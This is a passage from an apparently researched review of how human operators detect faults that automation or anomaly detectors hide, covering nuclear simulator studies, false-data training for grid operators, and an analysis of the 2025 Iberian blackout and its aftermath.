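One proposed remedy is software that shows operators which problem to deal with and how. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 47 participants on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone had alarms and on-screen procedures. About half also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and suggested an exact setting for the controls.

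Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed. The third began with a temperature control failure and escalated to an alarm flood and a risk of the reactor overheating.

People with AI advice reacted faster, recovered from alarms sooner, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported less workload than people without it, but the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. The group without AI scored higher on overall performance and situation awareness, although Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the results indicate increased situation awareness with AI. During the alarm flood, participants with AI found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow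 the advice precisely.

The comparisons are exploratory and cover many measures, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The results fit the lumberjack pattern in one respect, since people did the immediate task better but knew less about the plant. The experiment can't show how they would have coped with bad advice, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as close to optimal throughout. It suggests that advice that helps with one alarm may be less useful when many arrive together and operators most need help.

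### What grid operators expect

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports 15 questionnaire responses from grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said the grid now needs more active balancing because generation has become more volatile, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools had made some of them hesitant.

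Fifteen people can't represent all Nordic operators, and a questionnaire measures attitudes, so it can't show whether the respondents would notice a failure. Still, their concerns are close to Bainbridge's. In the earlier thesis, Svensson found that volatility had moved operators' work from monitoring towards action, but that experts expected automation to make it more passive again. If the experts are right, today's operators may be better prepared to take over control than their successors.

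### Which remedies work?

Researchers have tested better displays more than most other remedies. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on displays that show what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Most results were positive or neutral. The nine experiments that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. Only two experiments found that the extra information increased workload. The review records the direction of each result but does not estimate the overall size of the benefit.

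The most relevant results came from licensed nuclear operators, who responded faster to upsets, detected more process deviations and reported less workload when displays showed what automation was doing to individual components. When software ran the whole plant, separate displays of its activity didn't improve their response to upsets, and operators with these displays detected fewer process deviations and checked the system less. Perhaps the displays took attention away from the plant. A grid company might therefore do better to show the automation's actions beside the equipment they affect than on a separate screen.

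Displays that show the automation's limits could also help, for example by marking a state estimate as doubtful when a line has only one meter. Some experiments in the review included information about uncertainty, but usually along with other additions, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Van de Merwe and colleagues also warn that 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task.

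Another option is to automate less and leave the choice of action to people. In Griffiths's experiment, students who had to choose were 12.1 seconds faster after a failure, but they also made more unnecessary interventions. On a grid, these could overload equipment or cut off customers. This option cannot work for protection and other functions that must act within seconds, but it could suit slower decisions, such as how to relieve an overloaded line.

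There is far less evidence on how much manual practice helps. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that isn't practical. She based this on reasoning about how skills fade and didn't measure the effect. None of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis trained people beforehand on how the automation might fail, so they can't show how much such training would improve people's performance when they take over.

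Practicing manual control on a live grid would expose customers to trainees' mistakes. A simulator avoids this. A simple one can teach how the system generally behaves, but trainees need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate responses. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can present faults that are new to the trainees, and Bainbridge recommended using these to teach general problem-solving strategies. She thought the most reliable systems might need the largest training budgets, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

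## Have operators been tested on faults the instruments or detectors hid?

Very few researchers have used simulators to test whether professional operators can find a hidden fault. Most of the tests used nuclear crews, with 14 crews in the largest study, and the only known test on grid operators was reported without figures. No published test appears to have compared operators with a modern anomaly detector on the same hidden faults.

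### Licensed crews with false instruments

The best evidence comes from research designed to test human reliability analysis (HRA), which nuclear risk analysts use to estimate how often operators will fail at a task. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared such estimates with what crews did in a simulator at Halden, Norway. A similar American study used four crews. Some of the scenarios hid part of the problem, and *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) lists how many crews failed.

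| Study | What the displays hid | The crew's task | Failed | Failed in a plainer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | A leaking relief valve that read "closed" | Order a second valve shut within 5 minutes | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Halden | Emptying steam generators, with two of three level gauges stuck | Start emergency cooling before they ran dry | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Halden | A broken steam generator tube, with no radiation readings | Find and isolate the damaged generator | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
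| US | A pump that showed full flow while its water went elsewhere | Start emergency cooling within 45 minutes | 0 of 4 | Not tested |
| US | A broken tube, masked by incoming feedwater | Isolate the damaged generator within about 40 minutes | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The relief valve gives the cleanest comparison. Crews had used it to lower the reactor's pressure, and when they closed it again it stayed partly open, much as at Three Mile Island. All seven crews whose indicator correctly read "open" ordered the second valve shut within five minutes, but none of the seven whose indicator read "closed" did. If the indicator made no difference and crews were assigned at random, all seven failures would fall in the second group once in 3,432 times. Five minutes is a short deadline, though, and falling pressure might have revealed the leak later.

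In the case of the stuck gauges, the steam generators had lost their water supply. Crews were supposed to start "bleed and feed", in which they pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through the relief valves, once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. But two gauges had stuck slightly above 12%, so a crew that waited for them would never have started. The weak point of a symptom-based procedure is that it depends on an accurate reading of the symptom. Seven of the ten crews did not start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry, but all seven did so within the next 25 minutes. The comparison is less clean here because this version also included a weak pump that could distract the crew.

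A steam pipe was also broken when the radiation readings were missing, so we can't attribute all the extra failures to the missing readings.

All four American crews realized that the flow reading was false. A valve in the wrong position was diverting the water, and no control room display showed that valve. The plant computer relied on the flow reading, so its status tree for the heat sink didn't turn red. The crews presumably noticed that the water level in the steam generators kept falling. This is encouraging, but four crews is a very small sample. Even if half of all crews would fail this test, four crews picked at random would all pass it one time in 16.

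Crews did best when another reading contradicted the false one and they had most of an hour to work it out. Grid operators may also have contradictory readings, but they have at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the most critical limits.

Too many accurate readings can also hide a fault. In another American scenario, a failed electrical panel set off so many alarms that they obscured a loss of cooling to the seals of the main coolant pumps. All four crews failed to respond in time.

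The researchers also saw operators follow procedures word for word when this worked against a goal they understood. Some waited for conditions to get bad enough to match the written trigger. Many of the risk analysts had underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks, including the one with a valve that falsely read "closed". A company that relies on such estimates may therefore be too confident that its operators would catch a hidden fault. But the scenarios were much harder than most that risk analysts consider, and some of the deadlines were stricter. Some crews that missed a deadline still handled the accident successfully.

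### The Sandia and Idaho pilot

Adams and colleagues went further and made the displays look normal during an accident. Two licensed operators with 60 years of experience between them spent three days in a full-scope reactor simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. One supervised and chose the procedures, while the other checked readings and worked the controls. Sandia National Laboratories' *Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018) says the researchers wanted to know whether operators could recognise that indicators were wrong, and whether they would still take the right actions.

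The operators faced two kinds of accident, each once with true readings and twice with readings that falsely looked normal. In one, two normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and stuck, which let reactor coolant into a system that isn't built for such high pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck fully open. The researchers mixed in unrelated malfunctions so that the operators wouldn't learn to expect these two, which brought the total to ten scenarios.

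The core had enough cooling in every scenario. The researchers had expected false readings to make the plant less safe, increase the operators' workload and lower their ratings of their own performance. They found no significant sign of any of these effects.

The operators noticed some of the false readings. They remarked that some indicators didn't fit the actions they had just taken, and eye tracking showed they looked near the falsified displays. After one scenario they joked that it could be a cyberattack, and one scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island. But they kept following the procedures and left the diagnosis for later.

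It is hard to tell how much the operators contributed to the good outcome. Simulator logs show that automatic safety systems sometimes acted before the operators did. The researchers didn't report any runs in which nobody intervened, so the core might have stayed cool in some scenarios without the operators. The study therefore tested the crew and the automatic systems together. It also doesn't report how many false readings the operators noticed, or how quickly.

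The order of the scenarios also weakens the comparison between true and false readings. The operators had both accidents with true readings on the first day, when they were trying to diagnose each fault. They later decided that this was unrealistic and simply followed the procedures. The scenarios with false readings came after the first day, so any effect of the false readings is mixed up with the change of strategy. The operators also had trouble finding the right panels at first, which probably explains why they rated one of the accidents as more work when the readings were true.

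The test was harder than real life in some ways. A normal crew has at least three people, and often five, who can ask someone elsewhere in the plant what is happening. In the simulator, alarm sounds didn't come from the panel that needed attention, and some panels were missing. Other features may have made it easier. The researchers had told the operators to treat all the indicators as digital, and they later recommended changing the recruitment materials so that future participants wouldn't guess the test's purpose.

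Adams and colleagues wanted to follow the pilot with scenarios that mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure. That would be a much harder test, because following the right procedure seems to have protected the plant in the pilot. The pilot tested only one crew, so it mainly shows that experienced operators with good procedures and working safety systems can sometimes cope with false readings.

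### Noticing a fault without suspecting the data

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at Halden in which a simulated attack raised a reactor's steam pressure and froze the pressure readings to hide it. The operator noticed the problem by knowing how the reactor normally behaves, but didn't suspect an attack. Existing safety procedures were still enough to bring the plant to a safe state.

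When the researchers mentioned a possible cyberattack, the operator began to doubt other information too. That is sensible if other readings might also be false, but an operator who distrusts every display has little information to act on. A warning is therefore more useful if it specifies which readings are in doubt.

*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports a larger test. Eight nuclear operators each worked alone through four scenarios, with faults that could have been either technical failures or attacks. Before the last two scenarios, the researchers warned them of a possible cyber incident. Nobody raised a concern about cybersecurity in the 16 runs before the warning. In the 16 runs after it, three operators raised four concerns, about problems such as a pump that wouldn't start. The warning made no significant difference to the operators' workload, their confidence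 or how well they thought they understood the situation.

The warned runs always came last, so practice may partly explain the results. The faults were also designed to be ambiguous, so it isn't clear that raising a concern was the better response. But interviews with four crews in the United States and Sweden suggest the same habits. All the crews would investigate an abnormal reading, but three said they would first assume a technical failure. That is reasonable, since technical failures are far more common than attacks, but the assumption matters most when the two call for different responses.

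*Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) describes an experiment that Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho planned for autumn 2022 to study whether people can tell faults from cyberattacks. Participants would run a simplified nuclear plant with computer-based procedures and a "detection engine" that they could consult during both. The attacks could falsify what the operator's screen showed. The experiment would come close to testing how operators and detectors work together, but no results appear to have been published. Rancor is simple enough for beginners to learn, so results from it might not apply to licensed crews.

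### Grid operators and false data

After the 2003 blackout in North America, engineers at PNNL looked at how grid operators train. Simulator makers told the engineers that nobody had ever asked for scenarios with faulty computer data, according to Kentucky Living's *New Tricks For Training Grid Watchdogs*. Operators could practise losing a line, but the displays always showed the loss correctly.

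*"Partial Panel" Operator Training* (Dagle, 2006) describes how PNNL and a simulator company worked on changes to training software that were meant to make dispatchers lose track of the state of the grid. The idea came from aviation, where pilots learn to cross-check their instruments in case one is wrong.

Experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, took part in a pilot class. They worked a simulated shift with broken instruments or fake signals from hackers, had cybersecurity training, and then worked another shift. Spokane Journal of Business' *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts* quotes Dagle as saying that operators who knew the data might be bad found new courses of action and solved problems faster. Their responses also varied a great deal.

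Of the known tests, this one comes closest to testing the right people on the right kind of fault. The public accounts don't give the number of operators who took part, how many false readings they caught or how long they took. Apparently no group did the second shift without the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The operators also knew by then that the class was about bad data, a hint they wouldn't have at work.

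Operators might not have time to look for false data either. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid*, which draws on interviews and observations of grid dispatchers, reports that dispatchers can't check an incident for signs of an attack during their first response. Detecting an attack takes several people in different roles, some of them outside the control room. A dispatcher's realistic goal may be to notice that a reading can't be right and avoid acting on it, while someone else finds out why.

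### Can people find what a detector missed?

Lohfink, Duque Anton and colleagues tested this more directly in *Security in Process* (2019), although their participants weren't operators. They built a display for sensor data from a water treatment plant, where many readings repeat in a regular cycle. The display draws each sensor's readings as a coloured spiral, so a break in the cycle appears as a break in the pattern. The line is thicker where a detector rates the reading as more anomalous.

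Fifteen people with no cybersecurity experience, eleven of whom had a technical background, tried the display after a short introduction. All fifteen found suspicious measurements in a stretch that the detector had marked as normal, and 93% could identify the abnormal sensor.

This shows that people can see an anomaly in a good display even when the software gives no alert, but the test was easy in several ways. The researchers told participants where to look and asked them to find something suspicious. It was also the last task, and Lohfink and colleagues thought the perfect score partly reflected practice. The detector had in fact flagged the attack, and the researchers deleted the alert to create a miss. An attack that a detector truly can't see may be harder for people to see too.

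The task also had no penalty for false alarms, so someone who called every stretch of data suspicious would have got it right. In a separate task, about 15% of participants failed to recognise a false alert.

A study of air traffic controllers at Malmö in Sweden suggests that false data is much harder to spot when people have other work to do. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, had eight experienced controllers direct simulated traffic while some aircraft showed false positions, speeds or identities. The controllers knew which six types of attack might occur. They gained points for identifying an attack quickly and lost points for missing or misidentifying one, and every score was below zero. The average rose from −391 to −199 after a training video, though practice may explain some of that. The simulator was unfamiliar and controllers had to type their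 instructions to pilots, so the scores don't show how well they would do at their own desks.

### How much does a second observer add?

Suppose a detector misses 10% of dangerous anomalies. How many get past both the detector and the operator depends on how the operator does with that particular 10%:

share that escapes both = share the detector misses × share of those that the operator also misses

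Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 10% of anomalies. If the operator misses half of all anomalies, independently of the detector, then 5% escape both (10% × 50%), and the operator has halved the risk. But if the two rely on the same sensors, the operator might miss 90% of what the detector missed. Then 9% escape both, and the operator has removed only a tenth of the risk.

Ordinary testing might not show that an operator does worse on the anomalies the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 900 of 1,000 anomalies, and the operator misses 410 of those 900 and 90 of the other 100, or 500 overall. A company that tested this operator only on anomalies the detector catches would measure a miss rate of about 46% and conclude that the operator more than halves the risk.

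Suppose the indicator on the Halden relief valve falsely reads "closed" in 1% of leaks, and that crews miss exactly those leaks. A detector that relies on the same indicator would miss them too. Someone who assumed that the crew and the detector fail independently would multiply 1% by 1% and expect one leak in 10,000 to escape both, when the true figure would be one in 100.

The operator may also rely on the detector and check less carefully when it is running and raises no alarm. Experiments have found this kind of complacency with reliable automation. If it raised an operator's miss rate from 50% when working alone to 70% for the anomalies the detector missed, and the detector missed 10% of all anomalies, 7% would escape both, even if the two used completely separate sensors.

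Dependence between the operator's misses and the detector's can also help. If a field crew can hear a transformer humming strangely, the operator may catch the faults that leave no trace in the data. If the detector misses 10% of faults and the operator misses only 20% of those, the share that escapes both would fall to 2%. A separate source of information may therefore be worth more than a more attentive operator.

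### The missing experiment

To measure how often operators catch faults that a detector misses, researchers would have to give the same unfamiliar events to the detector alone, to operators without it, and to operators with it. Testing the operators and the detector separately isn't enough, because operators may behave differently when they know that software is also monitoring the system.

The operators should be licensed crews who don't know what the experiment is about. They would run a simulated grid while handling their usual work, including phone calls and switching orders, with alarms arriving at a realistic rate. Some sessions should have no hidden fault, to show how often crews intervene unnecessarily. Researchers would record when someone first questioned a reading, what the crew did about it and whether they acted soon enough. They should also replay each event with nobody acting,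 to separate the crew's contribution from that of the automatic systems. To test how much independent information helps, they could let some crews phone a simulated field worker who can read a different instrument.

Twenty events that the detector missed would be enough to tell whether operators miss 50% or 90% of such events. If the true rate were 50%, operators would miss 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time, compared with about 99% of the time if it were 90%. If the detector misses one anomaly in ten, researchers would need about 200 random anomalies to get those 20. They could test operators on fewer events by first running the detector on a large set of simulated anomalies and selecting 20 that it misses.

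Measuring complacency would take many more sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 50% to 70% when the detector is running, researchers would need about 90 sessions with it and 90 without. Licensed operators would have to spend a lot of time away from their control rooms, which may be one reason nobody has done it.

Some of what the missing experiment would need already exists. The PNNL control room that Wenskovitch and colleagues used for an experiment has 16 operator consoles and a video wall 12 metres wide. PNNL has also planned a critical-thinking course for grid operators and intends to evaluate it with simulator exercises, which could include false data. Skraaning's 2024 talk, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes experiments at Halden on failures that automation hides from operators, for example when a control system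 keeps working toward its target without detecting that a component has failed. These experiments come closest to the missing one, but they test operators one at a time, and the talk gave no results.

Even a well-designed experiment would probably make operators look more alert than they are during normal work. Researchers can't wait years for a fault, so they would have to include one every session or two, and crews who find faults that often will keep looking for them.

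## What did operators and emergency plans do in the Iberian blackout of 2025?

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. Half an hour earlier, operators were using a plan that Spain and France had agreed in advance for a different problem. The plan worked, but it also raised the voltage on a grid that had little capacity left to control it.

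A panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators investigated the blackout. The panel published its 472-page final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises it in detail. The panel found that many weaknesses combined to cause the collapse, and that none of them would have caused it alone.

### Two oscillations and an agreed response

Just after 12:03, the grid in Spain and Portugal began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. It died away by 12:08. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which large parts of the continental European grid sped up and slowed down against each other every five seconds. It lasted until 12:22.

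Operators had good reason to act quickly. In August 1996, power swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds and blacked out much of western North America, as Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*.

Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission operator, and its French counterpart RTE followed their common protocol for oscillations. They cut exports from Spain to France, switched idle lines in Spain back into service and set a direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power.

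Spanish operators switched in 11 lines. Extra lines tie distant generators together more tightly, so oscillations usually die out faster. Engineers measure this with the damping ratio. At zero, an oscillation stays the same size, and at 6% each swing is about 31% smaller than the one before. According to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the faster oscillation by 12:08, and from near zero to about 4% for the slower one by 12:21.

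EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is more critical of the protocol. EPRI is an American research institute, and two of Spain's largest power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. The review relied on the panel's earlier factual report, not the final one. EPRI measured near-zero damping during the oscillations and took this as a sign that the protocol was fairly ineffective. That inference is weak because EPRI chose periods when the grid was still oscillating.

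EPRI's other, stronger objection is that measures that damp natural oscillations between regions may not stop a forced one, which normally continues until someone finds and removes its source. The panel classed the first oscillation as forced, yet it stopped after operators applied the protocol. An event in the eastern United States in April 2026 suggests a possible reason. Voltage there began to oscillate when a line near several solar plants went out of service, and stopped oscillating when the line returned. An early analysis suggests that the plants' controls had become unstable on the weakened grid. If something similar happened in Spain, extra lines may have helped to correct the source of the oscillation as well as damp it.

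The same actions raised the voltage. Connecting lines and cutting exports reduced the load on the lines, which left more reactive power on the grid. To cut exports, operators reduced renewable output because most conventional plants were already near their minimum. Many of those renewable plants had been absorbing reactive power, and they absorbed less as their output fell.

### Reactors that people had to switch

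Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect to lower the voltage. Spain had few that switched automatically, so a person in the control room had to decide when to connect or disconnect the others.

When voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators disconnected reactors to support it. In one ten-minute period, according to EPRI, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage target of a direct-current link. Once voltage recovered, they needed the reactors again. Reconnecting some of them helped to hold voltage steady until 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). By then, about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use. Operators couldn't connect the rest in time because each connection took time to decide on and process.

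In hindsight, the operators should have connected more reactors as soon as the second oscillation ended. But voltage was within limits at the time, and a third oscillation could have pulled it down again, perhaps too far if too many reactors were connected.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
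| Same period | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and frequency drops | Further losses |
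| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, trips | |

The generation losses for which there are figures add up to about 2.7 GW in 78 seconds. A grid can often survive a sudden loss of that size if it has enough reserves. The bigger problem was that the disconnected plants stopped absorbing reactive power.

Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps a plant's reactive power proportional to its output regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it produces. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500 MW reduction therefore removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The generation behind the Granada transformer produced less power but had been absorbing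 165 MVAr, so losing it raised the voltage more.

Higher voltage then caused relays at other plants to disconnect them, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage again. The second large trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later.

Spain's voltage limits left very little room for such a rise. The country allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some owners had set their relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without a delay to let brief spikes pass.

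### Why load shedding couldn't stop it

When frequency fell, automatic relays disconnected pumps and then customers in Spain and Portugal. The panel confirmed that the defence plans had operated as designed. But the plans were mainly meant to protect against a shortage of generation, and frequency began to fall only after the overvoltage cascade was well under way, two seconds before the lines to France tripped.

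Shedding load probably made the overvoltage worse, because it left the lines more lightly loaded and disconnected equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. A presentation from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group (EPRG, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which load shedding raised the voltage, more generators tripped, and frequency fell further.

Disconnecting customers would counter the low frequency but worsen the high voltage, so no choice of frequency threshold for the relays could resolve both problems. Disconnecting generators wouldn't have helped either, since many were absorbing reactive power. EPRI lists a few automatic actions that could lower the voltage, such as switching in reactors or ordering large batteries to charge at full power. It also mentions cutting off the affected region to protect the rest of the grid, but calls this very risky.

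More inertia, meaning more spinning mass on the system, would not have prevented the blackout. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when inertia was higher. The panel concluded that existing defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

### What operators could see

Researchers gave crews false readings in the Halden simulator tests, whereas the main problem in Spain was that some of the most important readings never reached the control room.

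When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which was within even Portugal's stricter limit, so an operator watching that reading would have seen an acceptable value. EPRI thinks the voltage on that side had probably risen so fast that the voltage on the 220 kV side went too high. Transformers can adjust for this automatically, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment.

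Typical software would have missed the same problem. Albustami and Taha point out that standard contingency analysis checks voltages on the transmission grid but not the limits of overvoltage relays inside plants.

Small solar installations were even harder to track. Neither the transmission operators nor the local distribution companies could monitor or control most of those under 1 MW. When rooftop panels disconnected, the control room saw only that local networks were drawing more power. Net demand on those networks rose by about 317 MW before the first large trip, and the expert panel attributed part of this to rooftop solar disconnecting. Data from two inverter manufacturers later provided the clearest evidence, showing that rooftop systems disconnected as transmission voltage rose.

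### What they noticed and how they responded

Operators noticed that voltage was hard to control. Around 10:30 it had changed by about 45 kV in five minutes, and protection systems disconnected some large customers. EPRI reviewed recordings, supplied by Endesa, of calls between control rooms in which transmission operators discussed a shortage of generators that could control voltage in the south. Complacency about reliable automation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the blackout.

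Operators may have become used to the warning signs. On 22 April, voltage in the south-west passed 435 kV, and in places 440 kV, without causing a blackout. EPRI describes how people become less sensitive to breaches of a limit when earlier ones have ended harmlessly. This is plausible, but EPRI doesn't show that it affected anyone's decisions on the day of the blackout.

The shortage of generators began the night before the blackout. Red Eléctrica had assigned two generators to control voltage in the south-west, but the owner of one reported that it wouldn't be available, and Red Eléctrica didn't schedule a replacement. According to EPRI, this left fewer large voltage-controlling generators running than at any earlier time that year.

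During the morning, operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. After so much switching in a short time, the latest contingency analysis may no longer match the grid. EPRI says operators usually wait between actions to see their effect, though in an emergency they may not be able to.

Starting more generators would have addressed the shortage more directly. Gas plants would have taken too long to start once the oscillations began, but many hydroelectric plants start quickly, and some had shut down that morning. EPRI found no explanation in the public reports for why nobody restarted them. In the recordings, operators said the market's merit order, which runs the cheapest plants first, made it hard to get more generation in the south. The recordings don't show whether they thought they had the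 authority to override it. An operator who doubts that authority may lose time even when the law allows the action.

### Where time ran out

Operators had 57 seconds between the first rapid rise in voltage and the Granada trip. The panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts itself continuously, such as suitably controlled generators, could have limited the rise. Even an operator who understood exactly what was happening would have had to choose a reactor and switch it, probably several times.

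Even the official criteria for voltage problems are suited to slower events. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts an overvoltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN*. That was too short to count as a violation. The earlier oscillations didn't meet any of the scale's criteria either.

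Operators had a more realistic opportunity to act in the ten minutes before 12:32. They had time to connect reactors, but they had no limit for judging how many they needed. They would have had to recognise that the grid had become fragile even though its voltages were acceptable.

Software might be able to provide that warning. Albustami and Taha built a program that tests whether the next trip, line switch or drop in output would push voltage past the relay settings at any plant. On a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduced how the Iberian cascade spread, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' reaction time. It hasn't been tested on the noisy, incomplete data of a real control room, and it needs information about relay settings and voltages inside plants. It can flag a plant whose data are too poor to judge, but many plants might have had such poor data on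 the day of the blackout.

### The operator's defence and the producers' reply

In its own report in June 2025, Red Eléctrica said that several factors had combined, which went beyond the single failures covered by the N-1 rule. It said that enough generators were connected to control voltage, but that some didn't provide the control that regulations required. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that reactors couldn't make up for this because they are static devices that don't adjust as voltage changes.

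The producers blame Red Eléctrica. In June 2026, the president of Aelec, which represents large electricity companies, said Red Eléctrica had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional machines that can control voltage. She also accused it of failing to correct a known weakness in voltage control despite many earlier alerts, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Industry associations had said in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law didn't yet allow wind and solar plants to take part in voltage control.

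The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Spanish rules required generators to meet their reactive power target at least 75% of the time, and several large conventional generators fell short. But the rules imposed no financial penalty for falling short and didn't specify how quickly a generator had to respond to a change in voltage. A plant could in principle meet its target for most of an hour and still do little during a sudden change in voltage.

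Red Eléctrica is right that reactors are poorly suited to a fast rise in voltage, but that is also a reason to rely on them less, especially after the loss of a generator assigned to the same area. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Better performance from the connected generators, or another generator, could have supplied some of that reserve.

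The panel said it was not assigning liability. Its members included representatives of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, although experts from two unaffected grid companies led it. EPRI argues that organisations involved in a blackout shouldn't be its main investigators. The principle is fair, but it also limits how much weight to give a review that two of the power companies paid for.

### What the panel wants to change

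Several of the panel's recommendations would take urgent decisions away from operators. The panel says grid companies should switch reactors automatically, and generators should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible. Automatic switching is well established elsewhere, and RTE uses it for about half of its reactors and similar equipment, according to EPRI. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. Engineers have to coordinate the settings carefully, or the devices may switch too often or overcorrect. Operators would also have another automatic system to supervise.

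Other recommendations would give operators earlier warning. The panel wants control rooms to show in real time how much reactive power remains available, so that operators can see a shortage before voltage starts to rise uncontrollably. It also wants Spain to keep to the European upper limit of 420 kV, which would leave a wider margin between the voltage that triggers an alarm and the voltage at which generators disconnect.

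The panel recommends more phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second. These could help operators locate the source of an oscillation and choose a suitable response. According to Digital Substation, there were too few of these units in 2025 for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully. The panel also wants defence plans to react to fast voltage changes, and load shedding schemes to avoid disconnecting circuits that are exporting solar power.

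Finally, the panel calls for transmission operators, distribution companies and power producers to hold regular joint drills of their defence plans, measure their response times, and train together for restoration at least every three years. During the recovery in 2025, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed, and distribution companies and generators lost voice communications. More drills would probably help with restoration, which took hours, but they would help less in the last minute before the collapse, when even a well-practised crew would have been too slow.

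These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Voltage control has improved since the blackout. By late October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 GW of a possible 32.5 GW of renewable plants to help control voltage, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. The total had grown by 5 GW in three months.

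Emergency planning has moved more slowly. On 1 October 2026, the European Commission opened a case against Spain for not updating its blackout response plan, which was due in January, as RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) reports. Later that month, Spain's regulator reprimanded Red Eléctrica over coordination failures and called on it to take more control of the power stations that restart the grid. It also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

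## What happened in other emergencies when software failed or misjudged?

Spanish operators knew that voltage was hard to control, but they ran out of time. In Ohio in 2003 and Wyoming in 2025, operators had time but thought the grid was secure, because the software that should have warned them wasn't working properly. Forecasts failed in Texas in 2021 and in the Carolinas in 2022, but operators could see the shortage for themselves by the time they had to act. In Ukraine and Poland, attackers disabled the remote controls that operators would normally use to respond.

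### Alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in the US Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It started on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

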